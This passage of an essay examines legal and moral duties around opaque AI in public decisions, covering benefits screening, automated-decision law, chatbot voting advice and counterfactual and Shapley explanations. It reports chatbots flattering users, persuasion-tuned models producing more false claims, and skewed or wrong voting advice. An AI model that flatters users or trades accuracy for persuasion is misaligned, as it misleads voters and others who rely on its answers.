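Huq is probably right about an office that asks nothing. But the manager of the benefits office might ask the vendor how accurate the model is, hear that it sorts 91% of claims correctly, and buy it. A court might well be satisfied, because the manager inquired and received a true answer. Yet the manager still wouldn't know that seven in ten flags are mistaken. Lord Diplock's insistence on asking the right question could help a claimant here, if the judge sees why overall accuracy is the wrong thing to ask about.

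The courts have already been stricter about discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled on South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The supplier had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable, but held that the force had its own duty under equality law to find out whether the software was biased, and had not done enough to meet it. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* considers this duty, alongside Tameside, as a possible basis for challenging public bodies that fail to collect information about their work as a whole.

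Ministers also have this duty, as the education secretary's case showed. English courts do not review votes in Parliament, so the duty does not cover an MP who votes based on a chatbot's summary.

### Automated and assisted decisions

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's data protection law, has given people specific rights when a machine alone makes a significant decision about them using their personal data. The authority must give them information about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and have a human intervene. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which introduced the article, treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and as significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a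 loosening of the law, from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards.

None of these safeguards covers an assisted decision, even if the official nearly always follows the machine. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service makes assisted decisions about whom to bar from working with children or vulnerable adults. A barred person who seeks such work commits a crime. According to *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026), the service attaches an AI-written summary to every referral, around 1,200 a month. The caseworker reads the summary first, and the service has not published how often the summaries are right.

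The law treats a person whose case went to an official as having already had the human attention that Article 22C would otherwise secure. This is reasonable only if the official did more than sign. The data protection regulator, the ICO, found that some employers use suitability scores to make decisions about job applicants, although the scores were meant to support those decisions. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British personnel staff in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

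An agency can't avoid Article 22C just by having an official sign each recommendation. If caseworkers sign 60 recommendations a day and may not reject any, their involvement is hardly meaningful, and the agency arguably owes claimants the full safeguards. If their involvement is meaningful, the Tameside duty applies to what they knew. Either way, the agency needs evidence of what its staff do with the output. Few claimants could work out which regime covers them. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the British law on AI "patchy and confused".

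### Handing over a decision and closing one's mind

Two older rules of English law limit how far an official may follow a recommendation, even a reliable one.

When Parliament gives a power to a particular authority, that authority must use it itself unless the law allows it to delegate. An authority can break this rule without meaning to, as happened in *Lavender*, a 1970 planning case. The housing minister refused a company permission to dig for gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court overturned the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. The housing minister could have asked for his colleague's opinion and given it great weight. A caseworker may likewise consult a score, but a practice of stopping every payment that scores above a set threshold would leave the decision to the model and its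 vendor.

The rule against fettering discretion forbids an authority to close its mind. In *British Oxygen*, decided by the House of Lords in 1970, the government had a policy of refusing investment grants for items costing less than £25. A company that had spent some £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each therefore received no grant for them. The judges accepted the policy because an authority with many applications needs one, but only if officials remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The benefits office may therefore review every claim above its threshold. But if a claimant explains that the strange payment in her account was a loan from her sister, the caseworker may not reply that the system has already assessed the claim.

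Opacity makes this rule harder to follow. An official who applies a written policy knows what it already takes into account and can recognise a new point. When a score is unexplained, nobody in the office can tell whether it already reflects the claimant's illness. The safest course is to treat any point she makes as new.

Neither rule helps much if the statute leaves no discretion, for example by fixing the exact amount of a benefit. It is also hard to prove that an official has stopped thinking. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) examines how the courts' principles apply to officials who work alongside a machine, but a judge usually sees a single signed decision, which looks the same whether or not the caseworker studied the file. Totals across many cases are better evidence. If caseworkers confirmed 990 of the 1,000 flags when only 300 of the claims were wrong,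 it would be difficult to believe that they had open minds.

### European rules that do not apply yet

The EU's AI Act classifies many systems that affect access to public services as "high-risk", which would probably include a model that ranks benefit claims. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives applications for public benefits as an example of where opacity can make unfair treatment hard to detect.

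The law divides human oversight between the company that provides a system and the public body that uses it. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, the provider must build the system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override the output or stop the system. Under *Article 26*, also published by the Commission, the public body must follow the provider's instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), by the law firm Steptoe, adds that the public body must monitor the system and, if a risk appears, inform those concerned and suspend its use.

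The word "authority" is valuable because it excludes overseers who need a manager's permission to disagree. The provision on automation bias is weaker. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers, who only have to make awareness of the bias possible, and for neglecting how systems are designed and the conditions in which people use them. A caseworker who is aware of automation bias may still be unable to check a recommendation properly with only six minutes for each file.

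Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

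The new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives public authorities longer, until 2 August 2030, to bring systems already in use into compliance, unless a system's design changes significantly. The grace period also covers further copies of a model that was already on the market. An agency that buys such a model in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before these duties apply, while one that waits for a new design has to comply at once. The same law weakened the duty to train staff. Agencies must now support their employees' "AI literacy" but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

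### Why the Court of Justice excluded self-learning systems

The EU's highest court has gone further in one area, the screening of airline passengers, and told authorities not to use such systems at all. An EU directive allows police units to compare passengers' booking data with databases and with "pre-determined criteria" to pick out people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the directive. In June 2022 the Court of Justice upheld it but interpreted it narrowly.

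*A Directive altered beyond recognition* reports that, as part of its reasoning, the court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review. Officials cannot have settled the criteria in advance if the system may change them later.

The court was also concerned that if nobody can find out why a program singled out a passenger, that passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy in court. An article on Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that people need to understand a decision to decide whether to appeal it, particularly where the system might discriminate.

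These two reasons lead to slightly different rules. The argument from the wording would permit a model that officials test, approve and then leave unchanged. The argument from opacity also counts against many unchanging models. Rotterdam's 500 decision trees did not change between scores, but a welfare recipient still could not have learned from them why she was under investigation. The ruling interprets a single directive, so it does not ban self-learning systems from benefits offices, but it gives those offices a good reason to have a person examine every update before it affects anyone.

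### An American proposal for a record of the system

American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) has a more detailed plan for updates, in which an agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each system it uses in an administrative action. The dossier would record the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and would form part of the record that courts already examine when they review an agency's decision.

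A "material-model-change trigger" would identify updates that effectively change the rule the agency applies, and require a proper procedure for them. Suppose the benefits office's old model flagged 10% of claims from people with irregular working hours and the new version flags 40%. The office now treats these people differently, even though nobody has changed a written rule, and it should have to justify the change.

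Caputo would also have judges defer to an agency because it has audited its system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and no longer because of its expertise. This would give agencies a reason to test their systems, but the effect would depend heavily on the standards. A court could have deferred to the Dutch benefits agency on the basis of an audit as narrowly technical as the agency's own evaluations, while the discrimination continued.

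### The official's duties, from purchase to correction

English, European and American law differ a good deal, but we can combine their useful parts into a sequence of duties. We can test that sequence on the benefits office.

#### Before adoption

The manager has to do most of the work, because a caseworker cannot test a model while handling a case. The manager should first write down which decision the score will influence and what will happen to people who score high. If a readable model would perform nearly as well, the manager needs a reason for buying an opaque one.

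The office should then test the model on its own old claims. Staff should check these claims again without seeing the original results, which may be wrong. The test needs to be large enough to show what share of errors the model finds. Among 2,000 claims, about 100 will contain errors, so the office can estimate that share to within roughly ten percentage points. Among 200 claims, only about ten will contain errors, and the estimate could be off by thirty points. The office also needs to know the false alarm rates for different groups, and it should test the reviewers along with the model, as Ben Green recommends.

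The contract should require the vendor to provide what these tests need and to announce every update. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to those who use their systems. The manager should not buy a model from a vendor that refuses to help with testing and also disclaims liability, because the manager would then be responsible for a risk that nobody has measured.

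#### In each case

If Kaminski is right about statistics and guilt, a model's flag justifies opening the file but not stopping a payment. Before stopping a payment, the caseworker has to establish a fact about the claim, ask the claimant about it and consider any information that was unavailable to the model. As a check, the caseworker can ask whether the letter to the claimant would still make sense if the model had never existed.

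The order of reading probably matters too. Someone who reads the file before seeing the score or summary can form an opinion to compare with it. The barring service's caseworkers read the summary first, so they may expect the evidence to match it.

#### When the official and the system disagree

Suppose the caseworkers review all 1,000 flagged claims, find 270 of the 300 wrong ones and wrongly accuse nobody. They clear the other 730, of which 30 are wrong. That is about 4%, slightly less than the 5% among all claims. After a careful review, a cleared claim is therefore no more likely to be wrong than any other, however high its score was. The office should close the case and remove the flag so that it does not reach other teams, as the Dutch scores did.

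Rejecting the recommendation should take no more effort than accepting it. If a caseworker has to write a page to clear a claimant but can confirm a flag with one click, the office has in practice decided most cases in advance. A short written reason for either choice is enough, and lets the manager see whether staff clear some groups more readily than others, as judges did in Kentucky.

If a caseworker suspects a claim that the model let through, they may investigate it. But they need a reason specific to that claim, so that prejudice does not decide whom they check.

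#### After an error

When the office finds that it wrongly suspended the woman's payments and caused her rent arrears, it has to pay what it owes her, repair the harm and tell her what happened. A model repeats its mistakes, so the office should also look for other claimants with similar facts without waiting for them to complain. It must also correct the label in its archive, or the next version of the model will be trained on the mistake.

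The manager has to find out whether the error was a kind the office expected. If needless reviews rise from the expected 700 per 1,000 to 850, the claims or the model have changed, and the office should suspend the model until it knows why. If the number stays at 700, the manager should instead examine the office's rules, such as the one that stops payments during a review.

None of this is possible without records. The AI Act will require public bodies to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for decisions about benefits, since many Dutch parents were still seeking redress years later. An office should keep the logs for as long as anyone can challenge the result.

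### Does careful inquiry use up the time saved?

One objection is that agencies adopt these systems because they lack staff, and that officials who have to inquire this carefully might as well do the work themselves. Caputo gives an example of excessive procedure from American environmental law, where changing one number in an air quality standard took three years and involved 700,000 public comments.

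The benefits office's model finds 300 wrong claims in 1,000 reviews, while caseworkers who picked claims at random would need 6,000 reviews to find as many. Each review could therefore take up to six times as long before the office lost its advantage. A model only 50% better than chance, as Rotterdam's was, would find 75 wrong claims in 1,000 reviews. Finding as many at random would take 1,500 reviews, so the saving would disappear if each review took 50% longer. The objection is strongest against models that hardly work, and a manager who tests a model before buying it will discover whether it is one of them.

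Much of the inquiry also happens only once. Caputo points out that an agency can often reuse the evaluation of a system across many decisions, so the work of oversight grows more slowly than the number of cases. The rest of the inquiry can vary with the stakes. Huq would let its extent depend on how much the official relies on the system, and Article 14 of the AI Act similarly requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. In the benefits office, this might look as follows.

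| What the office does after a flag | What it can cost the claimant | What the caseworker must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Checks its own records | Nothing, if the records are in order | Nothing beyond the manager's tests |
| Asks for documents | Time, and a missed deadline | Make sure the office does not already have them |
| Suspends the payment | Rent arrears | Establish a fact about this claim and hear the claimant |
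| Demands repayment | A large debt | The same, with a second official who is free to refuse |

An office may underestimate the stakes of a step that sounds harmless, such as checking a file. In the Dutch affair, a check usually ended with staff reducing or stopping the person's benefit. An office should therefore judge a step by what usually happens to people afterwards.

Matching the amount of checking to the stakes of a decision does not always preserve the time a system saves. A model that selects files leaves the caseworker with fewer to read, whereas a summary saves time mainly by letting the caseworker read less of each file. For a decision as serious as barring someone from working with children, the caseworker has to read the evidence anyway, because a summary may leave out the one fact that clears the person. The summary may still help the caseworker find things in a long file, but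 the service should still allow staff time for reading the evidence.

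## What do citizens owe when they rely on such systems or are governed by them?

What we can fairly ask of citizens depends on how they encounter self-learning systems. They may use one for help with a ballot, officials may use one in the public's name, or one may flag a claim they have filed. An official can have a model tested on old cases before signing anything, but a voter has perhaps a free evening and nobody to run the tests.

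### The voter who asks a chatbot

In September 2026 Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He described his political beliefs and asked about the candidates' records, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). Such voters are still a minority. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15% of 1,892 registered American voters polled planned to seek political information from chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute found that about 13% of eligible British voters had done so around the 2024 general election.

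#### How far a chatbot can move opinions

Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how much a chatbot can change people's political views when instructed to try. In the *Nature* study, 2,306 Americans stated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them a chatbot that argued for one of the two, politely and with facts, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

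On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) puts the first figure at roughly four times the effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opponents of the chatbot's candidate shifted by about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). These points measure how strongly people lean. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 in support for Harris will still vote for Trump, so a four-point shift does not mean that 4% of voters changed sides.

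*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the much larger study in *Science*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Giving the model personal details about the participant added less than half a point.

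Facts and evidence were most persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but telling models to use facts also made some of them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that a system tuned in every way for persuasion would move people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods were probably a side effect, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

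The number of facts in an answer is a poor reason for a voter to believe it. Knowing that they are talking to a machine offers voters little protection either, since participants in both studies knew this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and the AI was still more persuasive.

All these conversations took place in experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long, fact-filled political discussion with a chatbot in ordinary life. As far as Johnson could tell, nobody had instructed his chatbot to campaign for anyone. The experiments show what somebody who controls a chatbot could do with it, not what happens when a voter asks for advice.

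#### What chatbots advise

Before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave fictitious voter profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat and asked the chatbots for voting advice. It compared their advice with the results from StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established online voting aids that match a user's answers to the parties' positions. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, report 200 profiles for each party in parliament, while Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500.

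The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, according to *AP warns* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' own announcement. One chatbot did so in over 80%. If some fifteen parties had each supplied the same number of profiles, these two should have come first in only about 13% of cases. The chatbots almost never suggested the Christian Democrats or the farmers' party, even to a voter whose views matched theirs exactly.

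Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, thinks a chatbot picks a prominent party on the user's side of the spectrum because it looks like a safe answer. He cannot confirm this, because neither the authority nor journalists can find out why a chatbot gives a particular answer. An individual voter would not notice the problem, because the pattern appears only across many profiles. A Christian Democrat who is advised to vote PVV sees a single recommendation that looks plausible.

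The press reported that AI voting aids for the 2026 Dutch municipal elections had recommended parties that were not standing. In answers to parliament, the interior minister said that such tools remain unreliable even under very strict instructions and that no Dutch authority has the power to act against them (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)*, 2026).

In the United States, researchers put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools before the November midterms. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about practical matters, such as registration deadlines, were wrong or outdated. If errors were spread at random, a voter who asked five questions would have a 53% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.861⁵). But the products differed widely, with Claude wrong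 about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

A chatbot built to inform voters may do better. *Fact check* describes Wahl.Chat, a German service that answers from the parties' manifestos and tells users when a party hasn't addressed a point. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used such a guide rated it as trustworthy and unbiased, and reported a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards the other party's supporters. Their trust doesn't prove that the guide was accurate, but voters can check an answer against the document it names as its source.

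#### When deferring is reasonable

People often have good reason to accept an expert's word without following the reasoning. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He suggested checking their track records, whether other experts agree with them, what interests might bias them, and how well they answer each other's arguments. A voter can try all of these checks on a chatbot, with mixed success.

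These systems have track records on factual questions. The American error rates are one example, and a voter can add to the record by asking about something she already knows, such as her own town council. But a developer may replace the model next month, which would make the record out of date. There is hardly any record for advice on which party to vote for, because voters rarely find out whether the advice was right.

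Goldman points out that agreement among experts counts for little if they are only repeating one another. Chatbots learn from much of the same text, and the Dutch test suggests that they can share the same mistake. Disagreement between them is more informative. In BBC's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*, chatbots broadly agreed on their advice to two fictional Welsh voters with definite political beliefs, but disagreed on a third, a lorry driver who rarely followed politics and worried about the cost of living and the health service. ChatGPT suggested Labour or Plaid Cymru, and Grok suggested Reform UK. Both had the same information about her, so something other than her views must have decided at least one of the answers.

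Interests are harder to judge. A voter knows roughly whose interests a trade union or party newspaper serves and can allow for them. But AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models select sources, as the researcher Rafael Batista told NPR. Chatbots tend to flatter, and this bias, at least, shows up in use. Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". A voter can test for this by asking the same question again while claiming to hold the opposite views.

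Challenging a chatbot is easy, but it nearly always has a reply. A human expert who gives a bad answer in front of colleagues risks their reputation, but a private chat has no such audience. If a stream of claims persuades people even as its accuracy falls, losing an argument to a chatbot is weak evidence that it is right. It is more useful to ask for the source of one important claim and read that source than to keep arguing.

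These tests work fairly well for facts but badly for recommendations, so Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist quoted in *Fact check*, advises voters to ask about the parties, not whom to vote for. Some questions fall in between. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Claude how to help stop a Republican from reaching the final round of the mayoral election. Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, and not for her rival Nithya Raman. The voter had chosen the goal herself, which makes relying on the advice easier to defend. But the advice depended on who was likely to finish in the top two, which she could have checked in the polls. Bass and Raman both advanced to the final round.

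#### The thinking we already leave to others

Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, argues that guidance is not inappropriate just because we cannot follow how it was produced. People already let others do much of their thinking. Elected representatives vote on laws for them, union ballots determine whether they strike, and doctors set the standards for their treatment. Courts sometimes accept another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning. Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour and thinks following an algorithm can be another example.

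Ferreira separates knowing what to do from knowing why. A child who avoids the stove because her parents told her to does not get burned, even if she knows nothing about heat. Ferreira calls this "mere conformity". He accepts it when it regularly achieves a worthwhile end, and he would judge an inscrutable algorithm by its results too. He admits that conformity is second best, because people who do not know why guidance works cannot easily apply it to new situations. But insisting on full understanding would limit them to what they can work out alone.

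Chatbots differ from votes and representatives in ways that weaken the comparison. Union members may not know why their colleagues voted to strike, but they know how the votes were counted, and voters who can't follow everything their representative does can still choose another one. Judging a system by its results also requires somebody to see them. A bank finds out which borrowers repay their loans, while a voter may never learn that another party would have suited her better. Ferreira himself makes an exception for activities such as education, where the aim is for people to understand. Anyone who thinks elections exist partly so that citizens form their own judgement will want to extend that exception to voting.

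Still, a voter who relies on a chatbot has a good answer to those who think voters should work everything out for themselves. Ford (2018), in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, treats voting for a party list as a form of delegation, and considers letting voters delegate to organisations, individuals or even algorithms. A woman who has voted for the same party for thirty years on her union's recommendation, without studying the manifestos, is also delegating. Unlike the chatbot's user, though, she has an adviser with a known position and officers she can confront at the next meeting.

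### The public in whose name officials act

Most citizens never use the benefits office's model, yet the office acts in their name and with their taxes. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young explains how people can share responsibility for an injustice without being to blame for it. She describes Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness because she cannot find an affordable flat near her work. No landlord or agent has treated her illegally or even badly. Her situation results from many people pursuing their own aims under accepted rules.

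Young argues that everyone who contributes to such a process shares a responsibility to help change it. This responsibility is forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting together. How much each person should do depends on their power, privileges, interest in change and ability to act with others. Young bases responsibility on taking part in the process and rejects Hannah Arendt's view that belonging to a political community is enough. A foreign resident who pays taxes and benefits from the office's savings may therefore share responsibility even without a vote.

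Young wants blame to remain possible where somebody has done wrong. This matters for opaque systems because an agency could otherwise invoke shared responsibility to avoid answering for its own choices. In her foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum objects that if people can neglect a forward-looking duty for years without ever becoming blameworthy, it is hard to see why they should take it seriously. Her objection seems right for people who knew about an injustice and could easily have helped. It does not apply to people who could not have known, such as most of the Dutch public while the childcare model was running.

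Annette Zimmermann, Elena Di Rosa and Hochan Kim apply a similar idea to algorithms in *Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice* (2020). A system that learns from the records of an unjust society can reproduce the injustice. Developers can correct some of this, but they have no special authority to decide what counts as fair, or whether an agency should use such a system for a given purpose. These are moral and political questions, so the three philosophers want citizens to help answer them.

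The benefits office shows that involving citizens is feasible, because they need no mathematics to have an opinion on how many needless reviews are acceptable for each error found. But involving them does not guarantee a just answer. Most citizens will never be flagged, and people who are angry about a fraud case may demand the kind of selection that the Dutch agency introduced after the case involving Bulgarians. Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim argue convincingly that the public should have a say, but a majority can use its say to burden a minority, so courts still have to enforce equal treatment.

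Citizens can meet this responsibility in fairly ordinary ways. Someone who reads about a new model can ask their member of parliament for its error figures, donate to an organisation that challenges it in court, or accept an invitation to a citizens' panel. The South African grant case reached court because organisations acted together on behalf of applicants who could hardly have afforded to sue alone.

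### The person decided about

A claimant has the same duties whether or not the office uses a model. She must give truthful information, report changes and answer reasonable questions. Suppose the office suspends her payment because the model flagged a deposit in her account. She may contest the decision without finding out what went wrong in the system, which is the office's job. It should be enough for her to state that the deposit was a loan from her sister and to provide what proof she has.

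One reason is that she lacks the means, since she cannot see the model, the training data or other people's files. Another is that the office claims something is wrong, so it should bear the burden of proof. Australia's Robodebt scheme reversed this burden, leaving many people to look for payslips from years earlier to disprove their debts.

Moving the work to claimants is also wasteful. Suppose each of the 700 people the model wrongly flags needs five hours to collect documents and write letters. Together they would spend 3,500 hours, about two years of full-time work for one person, and the same would happen with the next batch of claims. The office can instead look for a fault in the model once and correct it for everybody.

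The office must not treat silence as agreement either. Most of the parents in the Dutch sample who objected after the model selected them succeeded, but this does not show how many mistakes went unchallenged. People may fail to object because they are ill, ashamed or afraid of making things worse. In South Africa, where almost every appeal reportedly failed, it would have been sensible to give up.

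Whether a claimant owes anything to others in the same position is less clear. Young includes the victims of an injustice among those who share responsibility for ending it, because they have the greatest interest in change and know things that outsiders don't. A woman who has won her appeal could let a support group use her file to look for similar cases. That would be valuable, but if she has just spent a year fighting for her rent money, it is hard to see what right the rest of us have to demand it.

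### Do such duties ask too much?

A parent with two jobs has little time to test chatbots or write to parliament. If responsible citizenship requires this, people with money and leisure will meet the standard easily, and those whom the systems affect most will seem to fall short. Young avoids the worst of this problem by assigning more responsibility to people with more power. A statistician, a journalist or a union official can do far more about an opaque model than a claimant can, and so should do more.

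The objection also applies to the warnings about voting advice. The American poll found that young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to plan to use chatbots for political information. In Zhu's research, participants without a university education were more likely than others to enjoy a political chatbot and feel better informed afterwards, though that does not mean they were better informed. Following debates, reading manifestos and talking to other people, as the Dutch minister advised, takes time that some voters do not have. Just telling them to avoid chatbots could leave them with less help than before.

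Those who build and regulate these products should therefore do much of the work. The Dutch data protection authority has called on providers to stop people from using their chatbots for voting advice, but providers can ignore this as long as no authority can act. In the meantime, most people could take the modest precaution of using a voting aid such as StemWijzer, which asks 30 questions and has a public method. Zhu points out that people who don't understand a statement in such a voting aid often click an answer at random. A voter could ask a chatbot to explain the statement and then choose the answer herself.

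## Can explanations of single outputs put officials back in charge?

A caseworker reviewing a flagged claim may only need to know why the model flagged it, not how the whole model works. Software can produce explanations of single outputs even for systems that nobody can follow. With a good explanation, she could spot a bad recommendation and answer for her own decision. Whether this works depends on the kind of explanation and what people want to do with it.

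*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes three purposes of explanations. Recourse means helping a person get a better result next time. Contestability means giving a person information they can use to demand that a past decision be reviewed or reversed. Justification means showing that an authority may use the model at all. Justification, like Lazar's publicity requirement, concerns the system as a whole, so an explanation of one output can contribute only a little to it.

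### What would have changed the result?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in a person's data that would have changed the output. Usually a program searches for the smallest such change:

x* = the x′ with the smallest distance d(x, x′) for which f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the claimant's data, f(x) is the output (flag or no flag), and x′ is an altered copy of the data. The program runs the model on many altered copies, discards those that leave the output the same, and keeps the copy closest to the original, so nobody has to look inside the model.

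Suppose the benefits office flags every claim that scores 0.20 or more, and a woman's claim scores 0.32. Her account shows a deposit of €900, which was a loan from her sister. She has lived at her address for two months, and her working hours vary. The office runs the model on altered copies of her data and finds two true answers:

- The model would not have flagged her if the deposit had been €300 smaller.
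- The model would not have flagged her if she had lived at her address for 12 months longer.

Which change is smaller depends on how the office compares euros with months. A common method divides each change by how much that fact typically varies between claimants. If deposits typically vary by €600 and time at an address by 48 months, the distances are 300/600 = 0.5 and 12/48 = 0.25, so the woman hears about her time at the address. If the office instead measures how much time at an address varies only among people who moved recently, the figure might be 12 months. The distance for her address then becomes 12/12 = 1, and she hears about the deposit, although neither her data nor the model has changed.

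Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem. It means the office can choose among true explanations, and it may prefer the least embarrassing one. They call this kind of choice "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh.

Counterfactuals are most useful for recourse. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have earned her an interview can look for one. But the smallest change that would alter the result may be one she cannot make, such as being three years younger. It may also be unrealistic, because the program treats facts as independent when, for example, income affects savings. In the benefits office, recourse is mostly irrelevant. The woman's claim is valid, so advice to borrow less from her sister would only help her avoid a suspicion she did not deserve.

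To contest a decision, a person usually needs a different counterfactual. If the model would not have flagged the woman had she held another nationality, she has a strong complaint, even if a smaller change would also have prevented the flag. Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any counterfactual in which changing a forbidden fact changes the decision. But someone has to look for it, and such facts can work in combination. An applicant might still have been rejected if only her race or only her sex had been different, but accepted as a white man. Five such facts give 31 combinations to test (2⁵ − 1), even if each fact has only one alternative.

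Counterfactuals are a roundabout way to find simple mistakes in a record. Huang and Grote imagine a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because a clerical error makes her debts look too large for her income. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it was about her debt-to-income ratio. The bank could instead show Aisha her record and ask whether it is correct. Similarly, the benefits office could ask the woman where the €900 came from.

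Huang and Grote propose that people put their own questions to the model, with help from a caseworker who knows how it works. This would make it harder for the office to pick a convenient explanation. The number of questions would have to be limited, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. Huang and Grote also assume, for simplicity, that a machine decides alone. When an official makes the final decision, the claimant also needs to know how the official interpreted the score, which no experiment on the model can show.

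### How much did each fact contribute?

Feature attribution divides a score among the facts that went into it. One widely used method adapts a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among players. It treats the facts as the players and the score as the proceeds.

The method needs a reference claim for comparison. Suppose this is a claim with no large deposit, five years at the same address and regular working hours, which scores 0.05. The program replaces the reference facts with the woman's facts one at a time and records how much the score rises at each step. The result depends on the order, so the program averages over all possible orders:

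φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

In this formula, φᵢ is the contribution of fact i, n is the number of facts, and the sum runs over every set S of the other facts, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the score when only the facts in S come from the woman's claim. The fraction is the share of orderings of the facts in which exactly the facts in S come before i.

| Facts taken from the woman's claim | Score |
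|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Deposit | 0.11 |
| Recent move | 0.09 |
| Variable hours | 0.07 |
| Deposit and recent move | 0.24 |
| Deposit and variable hours | 0.16 |
| Recent move and variable hours | 0.14 |
| All three | 0.32 |

The deposit raises the score by 0.06 when it comes first, by 0.15 after the move, by 0.09 after the hours and by 0.18 after both. Its contribution is (1/3 × 0.06) + (1/6 × 0.15) + (1/6 × 0.09) + (1/3 × 0.18) = 0.12. The same calculation gives 0.10 for the move and 0.05 for the hours. The three contributions add up to 0.27, which is the difference between the woman's score and the reference score.

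The caseworker can use this to decide to ask about the deposit first. But the numbers are easy to misread. The table shows that without the deposit the woman would have scored only 0.14, too low for the model to flag her. Subtracting the deposit's 0.12 from 0.32 gives 0.20, which wrongly suggests that the model would have flagged her anyway. The two results differ because the deposit and the move raise the score much more together than separately, and the formula splits this joint effect between them.

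The numbers also depend on the reference claim. If the office compares the woman with someone who has also just moved, the move's contribution falls from 0.10 to zero and the deposit's rises from 0.12 to 0.165. Both calculations are correct, so an office could choose the second to hide that its model penalises people for moving.

With three facts, the program needs only eight scores. Rotterdam's model had 315 facts, which allow 2³¹⁵ combinations, so a program could only estimate the contributions from a sample. If a forbidden fact contributed to a decision, the claimant has a good reason to demand a review. A contribution of zero is weaker evidence of fairness, because other facts can stand in for the forbidden one, as the age of the citizen service number could in the Dutch model. Averaging contributions over many claims can help an auditor examine the whole system. Contributions are a poor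 guide to recourse, because they don't show how much a fact would have to change to alter the decision.

### Is a language model's reasoning the reason for its answer?

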